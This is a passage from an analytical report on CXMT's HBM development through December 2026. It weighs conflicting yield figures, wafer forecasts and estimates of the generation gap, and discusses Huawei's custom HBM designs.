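The model's inputs are informed guesses. Wang and colleagues inferred CXMT's weak 1z yields partly from its low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, and had no published HBM yield to check the model against. Still, 25% is consistent with the earlier expectation that CXMT would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026.

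### How many wafers, and why so few

Wang and colleagues expected CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025 to nearly 30,000 a year later, about 9% of its total of 350,000, and to 55,000 at the end of 2027.

A February report had been far more ambitious. Zuhair, in *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a "Large Chunk"*, relayed a claim from the Korean outlet MK that CXMT planned to devote 20% of its production, about 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM3. That is twice what SemiAnalysis expected for the end of 2026, and on its forecast CXMT would not get there until 2028. The MK figure was a plan, and CXMT had not yet stabilised the product it was planning to make. (A subheading in Zafar's article went further and gave CXMT 300,000 wafers a month of HBM capacity, but 300,000 is roughly its capacity for all DRAM.)

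Forecasts of finished stacks also varied. AI Frontiers expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips. Those figures are consistent only if "dies" means whole stacks, because 7 million stacks, at eight per chip and with 70% of the chips working, would supply about 610,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's September forecast for CXMT was 2 million stacks. Its later wafer and yield estimates imply a little over 3 million in the year, assuming that about 500 HBM dies fit on a wafer, which gives 15 good stacks per wafer, and that production rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

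CXMT also had a good commercial reason to hold back. It got more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, so HBM would have to sell for over three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. Meanwhile, a memory shortage was driving up the price of ordinary DRAM, and CXMT's average selling price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026. Although its DDR5 cost over 30% more per bit to make than the leaders', SemiAnalysis still estimated a gross margin above 70%. Digital Today reported in May that TrendForce expected the price gap between HBM3E and DDR5 to narrow sharply during 2026.

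The plans for CXMT's stock-market listing fit these incentives. According to Wang and colleagues, the prospectus does not mention HBM. It allocates 20.5 billion yuan to production lines and DRAM upgrades and 9 billion to research. Some of that money would still help HBM, because HBM dies are made with the same DRAM process. A company worried about US sanctions might also prefer not to advertise its HBM plans. The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026) reports that the July listing raised 12.56 trillion won. That is about $8.7 billion, roughly twice the planned amount.

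Low HBM output was therefore partly a choice, and CXMT trailed less in ability than its output suggests. The Chinese government may not leave that choice to the company. Wang and colleagues assumed the government would push CXMT to make more HBM when they forecast output of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028.

They also thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because customers would want something more competitive by 2027. In that case, the HBM3 delay might not push back HBM3E. Huawei and CXMT were also planning custom memory outside the JEDEC standards, which Wang and colleagues expected to close the bandwidth disadvantage. If it did, the number of standard generations by which CXMT trailed would be a poor guide to how well Huawei's chips performed.

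### The estimates in July 2026

At the end of July, industry officials told The Korea Times that CXMT trailed the Korean makers by three to four years. Counting from when Samsung and SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 gives the same gap only if CXMT had reached mass production by mid-2026. CXMT was reportedly still struggling to stabilise the product, so three to four years was closer to a minimum for HBM3.

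Financial News (2026) compared CXMT's HBM3 with the Korean makers' HBM4E and called the gap "at least two generations". The gap is three generations by the usual Korean count.

Some of the most careful organisations gave no figure for CXMT's lag. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes CXMT as the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker and a supplier to Huawei, but does not estimate how far it trails in HBM. In January, TrendForce (2026) forecast that the leaders would start mass-producing HBM4 between late in the first quarter and early in the second, but the forecast did not cover CXMT. In *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer for the RAND Corporation, Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) counted only three companies making HBM at a globally competitive scale.

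Industry watchers cited by Financial News did not expect CXMT to begin full-scale mass production of HBM3E until 2027 or later.

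## August to December 2026: HBM3E production and the current estimates

CXMT began making HBM3E sooner than those industry watchers expected. On August 31, 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had started production in small quantities. The US technology publication relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The sources said several Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Beijing-based Cambricon, were testing the memory with their processors. If all went to plan, these companies could use it in products as early as 2027, when CXMT meant to expand production.

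The Investor noted that none of the three companies had confirmed this. CXMT had not disclosed its output or whether any customer had qualified the memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described the August output as risk production and suggested that mass production could follow in 2027.

On October 28, two Reuters sources gave the first yield figures. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), they said 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and an update meant to improve yields, so it was apparently still changing the product. One source expected limited production to begin within two months.

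One source also said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. HBM3 moves 819 GB/s and HBM3E about 1,200, so if the source meant bandwidth, CXMT's chip moves less than about 1,000 GB/s. That limit is half the bandwidth of standard HBM4 and about a third that of the leaders' fastest HBM4. But the source may have meant heat or power consumption, and a single anonymous remark is weak evidence for a claim that matters so much to the size of the gap.

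Chinese chip designers had reason to buy CXMT's memory anyway. They could not get enough advanced HBM to raise their output, and HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. CXMT could therefore sell a product that was slower than its rivals' and, according to one of the sources, would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. A supplier competing for Nvidia's orders might have waited for better yields before starting production.

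### Is the yield 40% or 25%?

*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) describes two investment bank notes from early December that gave different yields. Nomura estimated on December 3 that about 25% of CXMT's HBM was good after final testing. Morgan Stanley wrote on December 5 that its checks showed CXMT entering mass production of HBM3E in November at a yield of about 40%, with a target of 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. "Checks" in bank research usually means asking suppliers and customers, so Morgan Stanley's evidence is probably no more direct than Reuters's.

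The two banks may have measured different things. Nomura's figure counts losses both on the wafer and in assembly, but 林 does not give the stage for Morgan Stanley's. Suppose that 40% is the share of dies that pass on the wafer, and that 70% of stacks survive assembly, as SemiAnalysis assumed for HBM3 in June:

final yield = 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, or 28%

In that case the banks almost agree. If 40% is already the final yield and assembly losses are the same, about 57% of CXMT's dies must be passing wafer testing. That would be a very quick improvement, since SemiAnalysis had assumed 35% only five months before November.

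Press coverage suggests that Morgan Stanley's 40% is a final yield. Articles compare it with earlier expectations of 20 to 30% and the leaders' 70%, which makes sense only if all of these are final yields. But people often quote yields without defining them. 许 reports in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段* that Samsung's chief technology officer put HBM4E's yield above 70% in June, long before its planned mass production. That yield came from reliability testing, so it doesn't show that Samsung made HBM4E as efficiently as it made HBM3E.

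Nomura's 25% figure has a different problem, since 林 says only that it covers "CXMT's HBM", without specifying the generation. In September, DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* had reported a final yield of 25% for CXMT's 8-high HBM3, matching SemiAnalysis's model for the same product. Nomura may have reached 25% independently, or it may have been describing HBM3. The publications may also be repeating a single modelled estimate.

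Something similar may have happened with HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which split a 20% yield for HBM3E into 30% at the front end and 70% at the back end. Those numbers multiply to 21%, but the wording is garbled and the split looks suspiciously like SemiAnalysis's. The article adds little to the Reuters account.

A final yield between 20 and 40% fits all of these reports. The lower half of that range has more support, although CXMT could have improved its yield between the October report and Morgan Stanley's note.

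The disagreement over "mass production" is less serious. Reuters's source expected limited production by late December and Morgan Stanley dated mass production to November, so they were probably describing the same step. That step was unlikely to be large. According to 林, CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan plant for stacking and packaging HBM in Shanghai had been delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year, so production in November would have had to rely mostly on other lines or on an unfinished plant.

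### The leaders started low too

CXMT's yield of 25 or 40% comes from a new production line, while SK Hynix's 70% comes from one that has been running for more than two years. 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) instead compares CXMT with the 10 to 20% that Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly managed at first, and by that measure CXMT has made a better start than either.

凤凰网 attributes the 10 to 20% figure only to unnamed reports. 林 attributes a vaguer version to Morgan Stanley, which reportedly said that both companies had started below 40%. If the bank did say so, that makes the general point more credible but does not confirm the 10 to 20% range.

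Even if the figure is right, the comparison may make CXMT look better than it is. A slower specification is easier to meet, so if CXMT passes stacks that run at little more than HBM3 speeds, some of the units it counts as good would have failed at SK Hynix. CXMT's customers are desperate for memory and may also accept stacks that Nvidia would reject.

A low yield doesn't prove that CXMT is many years behind, because the leaders' early yields were also low. If Samsung and SK Hynix climbed from 10 or 20% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, CXMT could close its yield gap on HBM3E in two or three years at their pace. Its reported target of 50 to 70% by mid-2027 would require much faster progress. The target seems ambitious because CXMT lacks their experience and some of their tools, but there will be evidence on it within months.

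### What the published figures refer to

Estimates of the overall gap since August have ranged from one generation to five years:

- **One generation.** 신 compared CXMT's HBM3E with the Korean makers' HBM4. Popa also put CXMT at least a generation behind. 장 reported a gap of one generation as well, but in performance, because CXMT's HBM3E had tested like SK Hynix's HBM3.
- **About two years.** The Investor counted roughly two years from SK Hynix's mass production of HBM3E to CXMT's small-volume production. 凤凰网 gave the same figure for progress on HBM3E and added that CXMT was also behind in yield and technology.
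- **Three years.** This is the technology gap in 신's headline. The article itself says three to five.
- **Three to five years.** The Investor attributes this range to The Information, whose sources were people familiar with CXMT.

*中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) concluded after the Reuters report that CXMT was failing to close the HBM gap even as its ordinary DRAM improved, but did not quantify the gap. The longest estimate of the year was still the one TrendForce had relayed in February from Shim Dae-yong, who put China more than five years behind in memory generally.

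장 and 신 each describe a gap of one generation, but they measure different gaps. 장 finds that CXMT's product is called HBM3E but falls short of it by one generation, at the level of HBM3. 신 treats the product as HBM3E and measures the gap from there to HBM4. Anyone who accepts both estimates should add them and put CXMT two generations behind.

### The gap in December 2026

The table shows the gap measured in several ways, using the Korean count of generations and SK Hynix's start dates for mass production. Each gap in years has two values, because CXMT's start could be the small-volume production reported in August or the mass production that Morgan Stanley dated to November.

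| What is compared | CXMT | Leader | Gap | Published figure with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name, mass production | HBM3E | HBM4 | 1 generation | 신: one generation |
| Tested performance, mass production | about HBM3 | HBM4 | 2 generations | Financial News in July: "at least two", but on a different comparison |
| Product name, including samples | HBM3E | HBM4E | 2 generations | the same |
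| Tested performance, including samples | about HBM3 | HBM4E | 3 generations | Zafar in June: three generations |
| Time since SK Hynix's first HBM3E | August or November 2026 | March 2024 | 2 years 5 months or 2 years 8 months | The Investor and 凤凰网: about two years |
| Time since SK Hynix's first HBM3 | August or November 2026 | June 2022 | 4 years 2 months or 4 years 5 months | within the range of three to five years |

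The one-generation figure is easy to reproduce. Counting by whole version numbers also puts CXMT one generation behind in all four of the table's generation comparisons.

"About two years" slightly understates the gap. It seems to come from subtracting 2024 from 2026, which leaves out five to eight months. The estimate is more accurate for Samsung, which was mass-producing HBM3E by October 2024. Counting from SK Hynix's HBM3E production to November 2026, the gap is closer to three years. The dates alone could therefore produce the number in 신's headline, but 신 was describing production technology, so the match may be a coincidence.

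The range of three to five years is harder to explain. When The Information published it, CXMT was two years and five months behind SK Hynix's first HBM3E and a little over four years behind its first HBM3, so the range is higher at both ends. The Information's sources may have been thinking of yield or the DRAM process, or forecasting how long CXMT would need to catch up. 신 ties the range to mass-production technology, but neither article shows how anyone arrived at five years.

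Most of the difference between the shorter and longer estimates depends on whether CXMT's product counts as HBM3E. If it does, CXMT is about two and a half years behind SK Hynix. If it performs like HBM3, the gap is over four years. This also helps explain 고's pessimism. CXMT has moved from HBM3 to HBM3E in name, but if the new product performs like HBM3, CXMT is still at the generation it had reached in July.

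The shorter gap is best treated as a minimum. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E for a customer with demanding tests and large volume needs, while CXMT has announced neither a qualified product nor a large order. However, the HBM3 comparison is probably too harsh if CXMT's updated version fixes some of the faults in the first. The experience CXMT gains from producing an HBM3E design, even a slow one, should also count.

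### How much memory will there be?

In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT's share of HBM revenue was too small to show up in Counterpoint Research's figures. Those figures, quoted by Popa, give SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Neil Shah, a Counterpoint vice president, told The Investor that CXMT's HBM was "unproven at scale".

According to 林, Morgan Stanley estimates that China will produce enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI accelerators, which would still leave more than 80% of the AI chips China ships without domestic HBM. Those two numbers imply total shipments of over 4 million chips.

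The forecast does not depend much on whether Morgan Stanley's yield is right. At eight stacks per accelerator, China would need 6.4 million stacks. If each wafer holds 500 dies and each stack uses eight, CXMT could make them all with about 35,000 wafers a month at a 25% yield, or about 21,000 at 40%. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to have nearly 30,000 wafers a month on HBM at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. This volume looks feasible at either yield, provided CXMT can stack that many dies and does not decide ordinary DRAM is more profitable.

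### Huawei's memory and China's gap

CXMT's gap is harder to treat as China's because Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, already uses HBM of its own design in its Ascend 950 chips, according to 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026). The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and the 950DT has 144 GB and 4 TB/s. Huawei planned two types of memory for these chips, according to 王 (2026) in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. HiBL 1.0 is a cheaper type for processing prompts, and HiZQ 2.0 is a faster one for training models and generating answers. Neither article names the memory's manufacturer.

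These bandwidths are for all the memory on a chip, so we can't compare them directly with figures for a single stack, but dividing by capacity gives a rough comparison. HiZQ 2.0 provides about 28 GB/s per gigabyte, while a standard HBM3E stack provides 33 GB/s per gigabyte if it holds 36 GB and 50 if it holds 24 GB. By this measure, Huawei's faster memory does not put China ahead of ordinary HBM3E.

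Huawei's next design looks more advanced. The company will present a custom HBM on February 16, 2027, at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a major chip-design meeting. The design has 4,096 data pins, twice as many as HBM4. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes this as twice the pin density of the Korean companies' current products. The design also joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper and allows more connections in the same space. According to an SK Hynix article cited by 王, hybrid bonding was expected to reach large-scale use only with HBM4E or HBM5.

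Huawei has not disclosed the speed of these pins. At 4 Gb/s each, the design would only match standard HBM4:

4,096 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s

Still, a wide and slow interface could suit a Chinese company very well, because its DRAM dies could be slower. The design has also been built as a real chip. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, explains that ISSCC requires measurements from real silicon, but acceptance there does not show that a company can mass-produce the chip. 王 found no clear link between this design and the memory planned for the Ascend chips.

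CXMT may well be involved. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, and SemiAnalysis reported in June that the two companies were planning custom memory together. CXMT's papers at ISSCC cover ordinary DRAM, but one describes a DDR5 chip that uses hybrid bonding between wafers, so the company is at least working on a similar technique. In 2024, however, Reuters described a separate HBM effort led by Huawei, and the Chinese site 凤凰网 infers that CXMT's standard HBM3E and Huawei's custom memory are different routes.

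If CXMT makes the dies for Huawei, its standard HBM3E may understate how well those dies can perform in a better package. If another company makes them, China has a second source of HBM, and CXMT's output understates the country's supply. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 starts from HBM3E production, so it may also leave out Huawei's custom memory.
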